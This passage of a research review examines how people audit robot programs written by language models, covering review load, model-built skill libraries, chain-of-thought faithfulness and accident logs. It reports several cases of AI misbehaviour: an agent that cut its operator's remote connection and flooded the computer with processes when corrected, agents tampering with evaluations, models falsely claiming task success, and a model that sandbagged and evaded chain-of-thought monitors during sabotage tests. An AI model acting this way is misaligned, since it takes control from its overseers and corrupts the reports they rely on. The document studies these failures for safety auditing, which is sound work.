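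The scoring is a bigger problem, because the critics that helped one group also graded both groups' work. The scores therefore show that people can satisfy a checker when they can see its findings, but not whether the participants understood their programs better. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare the critics' judgments with those of robotics experts.

In the interviews, one participant described accepting the automatic fixes without studying them: "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." This person planned to press the buttons again if a fix failed. Another participant got stuck because the fixes kept the arm away from an object when the obvious solution was to go over it.

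Participants could also choose which critics to run. One was unconcerned about joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. At the mug site, where people walk past the robot, turning off the joint speed critic would remove the most important check for the speed rule. Each site's operators should therefore decide which critics are compulsory.

### Steps, flowcharts and rules

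Other interfaces replace the program text with something easier to follow. *Cocobo* (2024) shows a generated robot program as a flowchart. Users can select one or more boxes to inspect or change by chatting with the system. Its study had 16 participants with limited programming experience. A flowchart makes branches easier to see, including the one in the toy program that skips `place`, but the reader still has to work out when the robot will take that branch.

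In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that Cocobo and a similar system called Alchemist leave users to verify programs mostly by inspecting text or code. SHRIMP instead shows a plan as a row of steps, such as "pick and place", which expand into smaller steps such as "grasp". The user can step through the plan in a physics simulation, change a position or reorder the steps, and simulate it again.

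Each of the 35 participants planned one kitchen task three times, once with each of three versions of the interface. All three included the simulation. One hid the plan, another showed only its main steps, and the third was the full system. People felt more in control with the full system than with the hidden plan (an average rating of 3.50 against 3.15) and found it more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). They also revised their plans more, about seven times per trial instead of four. But they didn't complete significantly more of the task with any version, and the full system felt like more work than the version that showed only the main steps.

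Schroder and colleagues conclude that seeing the main steps isn't enough and that people also need to interact with the plan. The data support this only weakly, because the version with the main steps didn't differ significantly from the full system either. The lack of improvement in task success matters more for an audit, because people can feel that they understand and control a plan without getting better results.

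A person can also review the rules instead of the program. In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into formal rules, and the system translates them back into ordinary language. The user confirms or corrects each rule and sets how strict it should be. A model checker then tests the generated plan against the rules. The 12 people in the study rated the quality of the plans and their own experience higher when they had this help. The system handles everyday plans, such as the order in which to escort family members to a counselling session, and doesn't produce robot code.

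For the mug task, the reviewer would read two rules regardless of the program's length, and the same rules would apply to the next program. But if the rules covered only speed and laptops, a toy program that jams the gripper would pass.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

No study in this report measures how reviewers of robot programs behave over months. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed code reviewers for months at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes).

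By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the figures don't measure how closely they read. The figures suggest that the problem was volume rather than special trust in AI. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month.

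The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and that they studied a single company with unusually generous AI budgets. The measure would reassure a robot operator even less, because new code can often reverse a bad software change but can't reverse physical damage, such as coffee spilled into a laptop.

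### An hour of reading for a few minutes of work

An agentic loop can produce the same kind of backlog within a single task. The reading time is

programs × lines per program ÷ lines read per hour

Suppose the robot needs ten programs of 40 lines each to get the mug into the sink, and the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour:

10 × 40 ÷ 400 = 1 hour

The robot may move for only five minutes, but it has to wait six minutes before running each program, possibly while holding a full mug.

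A rate of 400 lines an hour isn't especially cautious. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends staying below 500 lines an hour and reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, so this task's 400 lines would reach that limit. At 200 lines an hour, the reading takes two hours. If the programs are as long as the one that retried the grasp on the red cube in CaP-X, about 100 lines, the reading takes two and a half hours even at 400 lines an hour.

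The reviewer could save time by reading the first program in full and then only the changes. If each of the nine later programs changes 8 lines, this leaves 40 + 9 × 8 = 112 lines, or about 17 minutes. But a model may write a new program for the rest of the task, and then almost every line is a change. A short list of changes can also be misleading. If an earlier version of the toy program always put the toy down, the list would show little more than a new `if`, which looks harmless without the loop around it. An unchanged line can also have a new effect because the earlier programs have moved objects.

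Review takes the least time per run when the site approves one program and runs exactly that text every time. Reading the program once takes six minutes, which is less than two seconds per run over 200 runs. The site can then spend an hour on the review instead, with a second reader and a set of simulated runs.

| What the person approves | Lines to read | Time at 400 lines an hour | Main weakness |
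|---|---|---|---|
| every program in the loop | 400 per task | 60 minutes per task | tired or hurried reading |
| the first program and later changes | 112 per task | 17 minutes per task | effects of a change on the rest of the program |
| one fixed program | 40 in total | 6 minutes in total | situations the program can't handle |

The reviewer has to approve the saved program, not the instruction that produced it. Six participants in Schroder and colleagues' study noticed that similar prompts led to different plans. Sometimes the new plan put the steps in another order, which left the arm in an awkward position and unable to reach its target. A program that calls the language model while it runs can also behave differently from one run to the next, even if its text never changes.

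A fixed program gives up the loop's main advantage, the model's ability to respond when something goes wrong. A site can keep part of that advantage if the robot stops when the approved program fails and the model proposes a replacement for a person to read. Suppose the program fails in 10 of 100 runs, and each failure takes one new 40-line program to fix. The reviewer then reads 40 + 10 × 40 = 440 lines, which takes 66 minutes, whereas approving every program in a ten-program loop would take 100 hours for the same runs. The robot still has to wait six minutes after each failure, so the approved program should specify a safe place to put the mug down.

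## Libraries of model-written skills and the work of auditing them

Reusing functions that a reviewer has already approved leaves less new code to read. A skill library stores functions that a model wrote for earlier tasks and offers them to the model when it writes the next program. But a fault in a stored function can affect every later program that calls it.

### One success and a description

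The idea goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The software runs the program and returns error messages and reports from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 then judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four unsuccessful rounds it moves on to another task.

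When the critic confirms that a program has succeeded, the software saves the program as a skill. GPT-3.5 describes it in a few words, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 makes a rough suggestion, and the software finds the five skills whose descriptions match it best. The software then adds their code to GPT-4's prompt so that the new program can call them.

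In a new Minecraft world, Voyager needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting for each of four unfamiliar tasks with its skill library, compared with 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with it and none without it. The sample is small, with three attempts per task, but the results suggest that skills can be useful to a system that didn't write them.

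Checking is easier for the critic in Minecraft than on a robot. The game supplies an exact list of what the player is carrying, so a text-only model can tell whether the player has a stone shovel. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system, notes that the original couldn't process images. A robot has no such list and has to work out from its sensors whether it is holding a mug.

Suppose the mug program succeeds one evening when the room is empty and the laptop is in a bag. The library might then store this generalised version, with a limit on the loop:

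```python
def carry(name, target):
    """Carry an object to a place."""
    pick(find(name))
    for step in range(40):
        if not near(target):
            move_toward(target, speed=0.4)
    place(target)
```

The next morning, a new program contains only the line `carry("mug", "sink")`. People are walking around, and the laptop is back on the counter. The description mentions neither the speed nor the conditions of the successful run. A tool that checks only the new program for `speed` values will find none.

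### Nine functions from twelve models

In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues built a library for robot arms from code that models had written. They pooled every successful single-attempt run, across 12 models and seven tasks, in which a model had worked with low-level primitives and usage examples. Software extracted the function definitions by matching text patterns. Gemini 3 Pro then looked for logic that recurred often and wasn't specific to one task, which produced a library of nine functions.

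Fu and colleagues call these functions "verified", but none of the three steps tests a function by itself. The evidence for them is that the programs containing them succeeded. Text matching also picks up functions that a program defined but never called. And if a fault makes one run in ten fail, nine out of ten copies of the faulty function still come from successful runs. Selecting for frequency doesn't remove such a fault if many models make the same mistake.

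The nine functions are short, and the paper prints them in full. Most do geometry, such as converting a pixel into a position in the room. Reading them turns up several cases that a successful run may never have included:

| Function | What it is for | Untypical case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pixel_to_world_point` | locating one pixel in the room | the camera has no depth reading and reports zero | the camera's own position |
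| `mask_to_world_points` | locating all the pixels of an object | the depth image has a third dimension | an error |
| `normalize_vector` | scaling a direction to length 1 | the vector is almost zero | the same vector, unscaled |
| `select_top_down_grasp` | choosing the best-scoring grasp from above | no grasp is steep enough | `None` instead of a grasp |
| `interpolate_segment` | listing points along a straight line | an obstacle is in the way | a line through the obstacle |

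The error in the second row is the easiest to notice. It would occur with depth images in the format CaP-X's documentation specifies, although another function in the library handles that format correctly. The error in the first row is more dangerous, because the program receives an ordinary-looking position and may send the arm toward the camera. `mask_to_world_points` discards zero readings, so a reviewer who has just read it could easily assume that `pixel_to_world_point` does too.

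`interpolate_segment` works as described, but if a program uses it to move a mug from the counter to the sink and a laptop is in between, the mug will pass over the laptop. A reviewer can't find this problem by checking the function alone, because it depends on where the program uses the function.

The name `select_top_down_grasp` also omits how far a grasp can tilt. By default, the function accepts grasps up to 37 degrees from vertical, and the caller can change this limit. One generated program in the paper tries the default and then, if it finds no grasp, allows 60 degrees. Approving the function therefore doesn't determine how far the robot's grasps will tilt.

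### A repository found by search

*RHO* (Robotics Harness Optimization; Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a coding agent develop a complete repository of connected program files before deployment. In the main experiment, the agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, started from a skeleton of mostly empty functions.

In each generation, the software selects a repository from a pool and gives the agent a copy to improve. The agent can edit several files, run the code in a simulator, read error messages and use a vision model to identify what changed in the scene. The software then compares the new repository with its parent on two trials. If the new one earns a higher total reward, the software tests it on all 70 validation trials. The pool keeps repositories that are best on particular trials even if they do badly on others, since they may contain solutions that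 later versions need. At the end, the repository with the highest average reward controls the robot.

After 200 generations, which took 79 hours and cost an estimated $2,821, the chosen repository succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%) on the seven CaP-X tasks. Of those trials, 630 were new to the repository. CaP-Agent0, which calls language models up to 66 times per trial, succeeded in 68.3%. The repository needs no new code during a trial, but it still uses vision models.

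The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ widely. RHO's repository handed an object from one arm to the other in 86% of trials, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, but it restacked cubes in only 54%, compared with 89% for CaP-Agent0. On another benchmark, which moves objects or changes the instructions, a second RHO repository succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials, CaP-Agent0 in 18% and the VLA π0.5 in 13%. All these tests were in simulation.

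For an auditor, the main advantage of a skill library is that its code stops changing. Elmaaroufi and colleagues could search the finished Robosuite repository for the seven CaP-X tasks and confirm that it imported only NumPy and Python's standard library. A reviewer could also read all of it before the first run.

But the repositories in the final pool were long, on average about 1,750 lines longer than the skeleton. The repository for the second benchmark grew from 427 lines to 2,016 in 30 generations. At 400 lines an hour, reading those 2,016 lines would take about five hours. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect that moving such a repository to a real robot will require new values for the constants fitted in simulation, and somebody would have to review those changes too.

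### A check that approved an empty gripper

The second benchmark also shows how a model-written check can fail. In one group of 500 trials, the object that the robot had to put in a basket was in a new place, and another object was in its old place. RHO's repository succeeded in 12% of these trials, compared with 22% for CaP-Agent0. The vision models still found the right object, so Elmaaroufi and colleagues looked for the cause in the code.

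During the search, the agent had added a function, `verify_grasp_lift`, that looks for the object again after each grasp to confirm that the robot has lifted it. When the gripper missed, the function sometimes identified the other object, or visual noise near the gripper, as the target. It accepted detections with a score of about 0.02, although the vision models had located the real target with scores above 0.94. It then reported a successful lift, and the robot moved to the basket and opened an empty gripper. This false confirmation contributed to 325 of the 439 failures.

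In the other 114, the robot used up its 12 grasp attempts on a list of positions tuned to the object's old place. The repository also contained special code for some products, including barbecue sauce and orange juice. The robot succeeded with those two about a third of the time, but never with ketchup or three other products that had no special code.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues describe their repositories as highly interpretable, and this analysis partly supports that. They could trace most of the failures to one named function, but only after the failures had happened. Someone reviewing the code beforehand might well have considered a function that verifies every grasp a strength. More checks don't necessarily help. Of four repositories the researchers compared, the one with the densest checking code reported failures without correcting them and had the lowest success rate, at 18%.

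### Why the burden grows faster than the line count

Suppose a careful review leaves each function with a 2% chance of an unnoticed fault. If a program reaches 30 functions, directly or through other functions, the chance that it meets at least one faulty function is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or 45%, assuming that the faults are independent. With ten functions it is 18%. To keep the risk for 30 functions below 5%, the chance of a fault in each would have to be under 0.17%, or about one in 600. So the larger the library, the better the review of each function has to be.

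Independence between faults is a strong assumption. If one model wrote all 30 functions and misunderstood the same camera convention throughout, the faults would tend to occur together. The chance of at least one fault could then be as low as 2%, but a program with any faults would contain many. A fault also does no harm in a run that never triggers it.

Functions that work by themselves can also fail in combination. For example, one may leave the gripper closed when the next needs it to be open. Thirty functions form 435 pairs and 60 form 1,770, so doubling the library roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In most pairs the functions never affect each other, but the reviewer has to work out in which pairs they do.

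Any change to a shared function can break the programs that call it. Suppose someone lowers the speed in `carry` from 0.4 to 0.25 metres per second to comply with the speed rule. If each pass of the loop takes one second, 40 passes used to cover up to 16 metres and now cover only 10. The mug still reaches the sink. But a program that carries a basket to a laundry room 12 metres away, which nobody has edited, now runs out of passes on the way and calls `place` before the robot arrives.

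A change can also alter the meaning of a function's output while its inputs and outputs look the same. The CaP-X library describes rotations with four numbers in the order w, x, y, z, while some other software puts w last. If someone switched `rotation_matrix_to_quaternion` to the other order, it would still return four numbers, and Python would raise no error. For a gripper pointing straight down, it would return 1, 0, 0, 0, which functions that still use the old order would treat as a gripper pointing straight up.

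### Keeping a library under control

A site can pin versions so that each program uses the exact text of the functions it passed review with. The laundry program would then keep the old `carry` until someone had tested it with the new one. It would also keep the speed of 0.4, so to make a safety correction, the site needs a list of every program pinned to the old version. The pins should also cover the vision models behind `find`.

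Functions can also check their preconditions in code. `carry` could exit immediately if the target is more than 10 metres away, and `verify_grasp_lift` could reject any detection with a score below 0.5. But someone has to recognise the assumption before they can write the check. The distance limit in `carry` is easy to overlook because it has to be calculated from the speed, the number of passes and the duration of each pass.

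Regression tests repeat old tasks after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. RHO's 70 validation trials could be used for this, but the final choice depends on average reward, so a repository that newly completes five tasks and fails three that used to work can still be chosen. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu et al.) lists improving agent software without such regressions as an open problem. Repeating the tests also takes time. RHO's trials averaged 189 seconds, so 70 of them would take 3.7 hours if run one after another. A record of which functions call which lets a site repeat only the affected tests, but this saves little time when the change is in a function that almost every task uses. The old tests also would not have exposed the faulty lift check if they all had the objects in their usual places.

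An origin record lists the model, prompt and run that produced a function, and the tests that function has passed. RHO saves each accepted repository with its parent and its scores, so an auditor can find the generation in which `verify_grasp_lift` first appeared. But the researchers couldn't reliably tell from these records what type of change each step had made. Origins are also less clear for the nine CaP-X functions, which one model distilled from the work of twelve.

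The tests need protection because anyone who can change them can decide what enters the library. In a preliminary RHO run, the researchers told an agent to stop writing fixed solutions for individual trials, and it responded by cutting the operator's remote connection and flooding the computer with processes. The researchers now keep the evaluation files out of the agent's reach and reject any repository that alters a protected file. This check rejected no repositories in their main run. Elmaaroufi and colleagues also cite *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), in which agents doing machine-learning work tried to tamper with the evaluation in about half of the episodes until the researchers locked it.

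Locking the tests doesn't stop someone from editing a skill after it has passed them. A site can detect such edits by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with each approval and checking the skill against it before every run. The hash should also cover the skill's description, because in a library like Voyager's the description determines when the model is given the skill. An attacker could leave the code of `carry` unchanged but describe it as a safe way to move things near people.

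Deleting skills reduces the amount of code to review, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues suggest making a repository's size part of its score in future searches. A tool can often find functions that nothing calls in a fixed repository, but a library with retrieval may later supply the model with a skill that no program currently calls, so the site needs a log of what the model retrieves and uses. Rare use is also a poor reason to delete a function that recovers a slipping mug. Instead of deleting a doubtful skill, a site can stop offering it to the model and keep the file for approved programs that still depend on it.

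## Executed code compared with the model's own explanations

The function `verify_grasp_lift` in RHO's repository reported successful lifts when the gripper was empty. Language models make similar reports in plain English, and they also write comments, plans and explanations. An auditor has to decide how much to trust this text compared with the code that ran.

### Command, outcome and reason

If the robot spills coffee into the laptop while running the mug program, an investigator will want to know what the program commanded, what the robot did, and why the model wrote the program that way.

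The executed program and its execution trace show what the program commanded. The line `move_toward("sink", speed=0.4)` caused the request for 0.4 metres per second, so nobody has to rely on a description of it. A log of the action chunks a VLA emitted is just as faithful, because those chunks caused the motion. The program's record is easier to use than that log because it contains named operations and conditions.

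Neither the code nor the explanation shows what actually happened. A speed limiter may have cut the commanded speed from 0.4 to 0.25, or the mug may have slipped. Only measurements such as joint positions, gripper width and camera images can show the outcome.

None of these records contains the reason for the 0.4. The model could have copied the number from a worked example about a spoon in the invented prompt for the mug program. If the investigator asks the model why it used 0.4, it may answer that this is a moderate speed that avoids spills, which sounds sensible even if the number came from the spoon example. A better test is to change the suspected cause by putting 0.2 in the spoon example, generating the program several more times, and checking whether its speed changes to 0.2.

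### The parts of a program that only explain

Not everything in a program file has an effect on the robot:

```python
# Move slowly because people may be nearby.
move_toward("sink", speed=0.4)
```

The first line is a comment explaining the code, and the robot would move the same way without it. The explanation is wrong here, because 0.4 breaks the site's rule for moving near people. Names can also mislead, as `angular_velocity_penalty` did in Eureka. Kim and colleagues found that a model's statements about following safety rules could be false too.

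In an agentic loop, a comment can affect the robot indirectly, because the model may read its earlier programs before it writes the next one. For example, a wrong guess about the table's height in a comment can lead the model to use a wrong number in the next program.

The code also contains actions that the robot never took. The mug program with the bounded loop ends in either `place("sink")` or `stop()`. Each completed run executes only one of them, and the trace shows which one.

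### Claims of success

In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues also tested what models report about outcomes. A model ends an attempt by calling `done`, with a short report and a true-or-false claim of success. A hidden verifier checks the simulated objects and never shows the model its verdict, so the researchers can compare the two. These are the failed attempts of the three strongest configurations:

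| Configuration | Failed attempts | Reported failure | Wrongly claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

All the attempts without a claim hit a limit on calls or movement time before the model judged whether it had succeeded, so they don't count as wrong judgments. Among the remaining failures, Opus wrongly claimed success in about half (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), and Astra in 3 of 17.

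An operator who is told that a task is done needs to know what share of such claims are true. Astra claimed success 57 times and was right 54 times, or 95%. Opus was right in 36 of 49 claims with the reference harness and 30 of 41 with Claude Code. Both rates are about 73%, so more than one in four of its success claims were false.

The models had to judge the result from camera images, contact signals and the robot's own state, so these errors don't show an intent to deceive. But a model that mistakes a mug beside the rack for a mug on the rack makes the same false claim as a model that lies. In either case, a site should confirm success with its own measurement.

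### Does a chain of thought show the reason?

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it often looks like a record of their reasons. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They have doubted that it always does since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on language models since then. Early tests altered the reasoning text, or cut it short and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing text to reach it. Later work, including a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues, found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too. Other researchers have shown that many measures of faithfulness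 are poor at identifying causes.

Safety researchers also use a more modest standard, monitorability. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines it as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A chain of thought can meet this standard even if it omits most of the model's computation, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour.

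OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

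OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but the system card also reports a decrease in monitorability in the standard evaluations. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging relied on reasoning text, some of that improvement could come from lower monitorability.

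The overview mentions no robot tests. The result still matters for code as policy because Astra was the most successful model in CodeActionBench and OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

### Reasoning text in VLAs

Some VLAs write reasoning text before they emit actions, which seems to give them the readable layer they otherwise lack. Researchers can measure whether the actions follow the text.

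*Fast ECoT* (2025) adapts the test of cutting the reasoning short. If A is the action after the full reasoning and Aᵢ is the action after only the first i steps, the measure is the distance between them:

|A − Aᵢ|

The distance is the sum of the differences in each number of the action. A large distance means the action depended on the missing steps. The distance was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning, so the robot would have done nearly the same thing without the text. The researchers suspect this is because their model started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning.

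In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning DeepThinkVLA writes before every chunk of ten actions with the robot's motion. They searched the text from 1,509 simulated episodes for intentions to grasp or release something, then measured how the gripper's fingers moved during the next chunk. The fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved more than 2 millimetres in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the other 76.1%.

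The last figure overstates the problem, because a robot still approaching a pot can correctly write that it is going to grasp it, even though its fingers will not close until a later chunk. The contradictions are more serious, since the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened when the text indicated a release.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning in 100 episodes to see what would happen:

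| Reasoning text given to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| its own | 86% |
| correct reasoning | 89% |
| its own, with "grasp" and "release" swapped | 91% |
| gibberish | 90% |
| none | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, although 100 episodes can't rule out an effect of about 10 percentage points. The text did influence the robot, since even with no reasoning, the gripper commands differed from the originals in 18.6% of the edited chunks. But correct text didn't shift the actions in the right direction, and reversed text didn't reverse them.

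Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a different result from the same model. Their ten tasks share one scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. When they changed the object in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", the success rate collapsed. Inserting the reasoning that the model writes for the correct instruction raised it by 47.8 percentage points, but it stayed 38 points below normal. Changing the objects only in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

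So DeepThinkVLA's text can steer the robot, at least by naming the object when the image doesn't show which one is meant. In most of Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was intact and the text had less to add. Trinh and colleagues point out that this dependence has a drawback, because anyone who can edit the text before the model turns it into actions can redirect the robot.

The effect of correcting a model's reasoning also differs between models. Karnik and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a simulated car. At one junction it wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With corrected reasoning, it braked. The researchers then used a second model to steer Alpamayo's reasoning toward correct statements as it wrote. On 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3%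 to 10.7%. When they steered DeepThinkVLA in the same way, the accuracy of its statements about whether it held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

Even Alpamayo doesn't always drive the way its text describes. When Foutter and colleagues edited a cyclist into a driving scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. Another driving model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

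The larger test uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to make five comparisons for each decision, such as whether the description fits the camera image and whether the planned path fits the stated justification. A decision counts as consistent only if it passes all five. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a model trained only to match human driving made consistent decisions in 43.4% of cases. Training that also rewarded consistency raised this to 61.4% but increased the error in the planned path by about 4%.

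Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could choose its path directly from the camera image and write a matching justification that plays no part in the choice. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the text and check whether the path changes with it. If "keep to the lane" is changed to "turn right", a faithful model should turn right.

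### Using the text as a promise

Text that doesn't reveal the cause of an action can still be useful for checking it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" but sometimes grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the plans were reliable, and most failures came from the actions. The system therefore generates up to ten action sequences for each step of the plan, simulates them, and executes the first whose predicted result GPT-4o judges to match the plan. This improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks.

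Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between plan and result a faithfulness gap, but they use "faithfulness" differently from Foutter and colleagues. Their check compares a written command with an outcome and doesn't explain why the model chose the soup. It does give an auditor of a VLA something closer to a line of code, a statement made in advance that the motion either fulfils or doesn't. The check also needs a simulation and a second model, both of which can be wrong.

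### What reasoning text can add to code

Defenders of reasoning text can reply that code leaves out intentions. Suppose a model writes the usual mug program, but its chain of thought includes the sentence "The route crosses the laptop, but going around would take too long." The program doesn't show this decision, but a reviewer who reads the sentence will stop the program.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, makes a similar case. It accepts that a chain of thought doesn't represent a model's full computation, but treats it as something a monitor can observe besides the prompt, the actions and the final output. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has also said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

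The sentence about the laptop justifies stopping the program even if it doesn't reflect the real cause of the route, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A reassuring sentence deserves much less weight. If the model writes that the route is clear, someone still has to check it.

Silence is weak evidence too, and it gets weaker as monitorability falls. Suppose a model knowingly ignores a hazard in 1% of its programs, and its reasoning gives this away in 80% of those cases. If there are no false alarms, the risk that remains after a reviewer finds nothing suspicious is

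0.01 × 0.2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

If the reasoning reveals it in only 40% of cases, the remaining risk is 0.6%, three times as high, even though the reviewer sees the same text, with nothing suspicious in it.

Reasoning text may be least informative for simple programs. Trinh and colleagues describe an argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model has to write down its reasoning when it can't solve a task otherwise. OpenAI likewise suspects that the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can probably write the five-line mug program without writing out its reasoning first, so any reasoning text it does produce need not explain the `0.4`.

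Future models may write out less of their reasoning in a form people can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's looped transformer, a design that runs data through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They worried mainly that other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning steps. Even then, people could still inspect a generated program, because it must be valid Python for the interpreter to run it. The reviewer of the mug program could still find the `0.4` and reject it without knowing where it came from.

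## Program logs as evidence after a physical incident

Suppose nobody rejects the `0.4`, and the robot runs the original mug program while people are in the room and the laptop is on the counter. On its way to the sink, the arm knocks the laptop to the floor. An investigator would have four possible causes to consider: the software recorded the wrong position for an object, the planner chose a bad path, the controller didn't follow the path, or a person moved something.

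### Narrowing down the cause

The program text excludes none of the four, and it doesn't show how far the robot got. A log of the calls does:

```
10:13:55.0  find("mug")                     -> mug at (0.62, 0.10)
10:13:56.0  pick(mug)                       -> done
10:14:05.9  near("sink")                    -> False
10:14:06.0  move_toward("sink", speed=0.4)  -> protective stop at 10:14:06.8
```

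The mug left a coffee ring on the counter at the position that `find` returned, so the robot located the mug correctly. Without the ring or a saved picture, the investigator would know only which position the program received.

The investigator needs the planner's own log for the laptop's position and the arm's path. At the start of each call, `move_toward` takes one picture, locates the obstacles and plans up to a second of movement. At 10:14:06.0 it located the laptop 10 centimetres to the side of the path. The path was reasonable for that position, so either the position was wrong, the arm left the path, or the laptop moved.

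The joint states show that the hand stayed within 5 millimetres of the path until 10:14:06.8, when the motor currents jumped. This rules out a controller fault. The saved picture shows the laptop where the planner located it. Video from a camera in the room shows someone sliding the laptop 15 centimetres toward the arm at 10:14:06.4, which put it 5 centimetres across the path.

| Record added | What it excludes | What remains possible |
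|---|---|---|
| program text | none of the four causes | all four |
| calls and returned values | wrong position for the mug | wrong position for the laptop, bad path, controller fault, human movement |
| planner's map and path | bad path | wrong position for the laptop, controller fault, human movement |
| joint states | controller fault | wrong position for the laptop, human movement |
| robot's picture and room video | wrong position for the laptop | human movement, which the video shows |

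The accident needed the push, the speed of `0.4` metres per second and a planner that used one picture for a whole second. The hand covered 32 centimetres in the 0.8 seconds before it hit the laptop. At the site's limit of 0.25 metres per second, ignoring the time the arm needs to speed up, the one-second call would have ended after 25 centimetres, 7 centimetres short of the laptop, and the next call would have taken a new picture. *AUDITA* (2026), which compiles 42 public records of robot accidents, also reports that whenever several failures contributed to an accident, all of them were needed to cause it.

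If the robot hadn't saved its picture, the conclusion would depend on whether the room camera's clock agreed with the robot's. If the camera's clock was half a second fast, the push came at 10:14:05.9, just before the robot took its picture, and the planner must have put the laptop in the wrong place. The investigator can check the clocks against each other because the collision shows up in both the video and the motor currents.

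### Robot black boxes

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for it. The box receives data from the robot but can't influence it. Its records can hold the commanded and actual positions of each motor, camera images, users' commands, and a code for each decision with a reason. If a language model wrote the robot's program, the decision code could identify the line that was running. The recorded reason would be weaker evidence, because a model's explanation may not match what produced the program.

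All these fields are optional, and the suggested recording intervals are too long to capture the mug accident reliably. The draft suggests recording motor values about every 2 seconds and pictures about every 10 seconds. The last call lasted 0.8 seconds, so the chance of a motor record during it is about 40% (0.8 ÷ 2). The chance of a picture in the 0.4 seconds between the push and the collision is about 4% (0.4 ÷ 10).

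The box also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. It holds 400 records, one every 2 seconds, which covers about 13 minutes, so someone has to save the data soon after an accident. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds.

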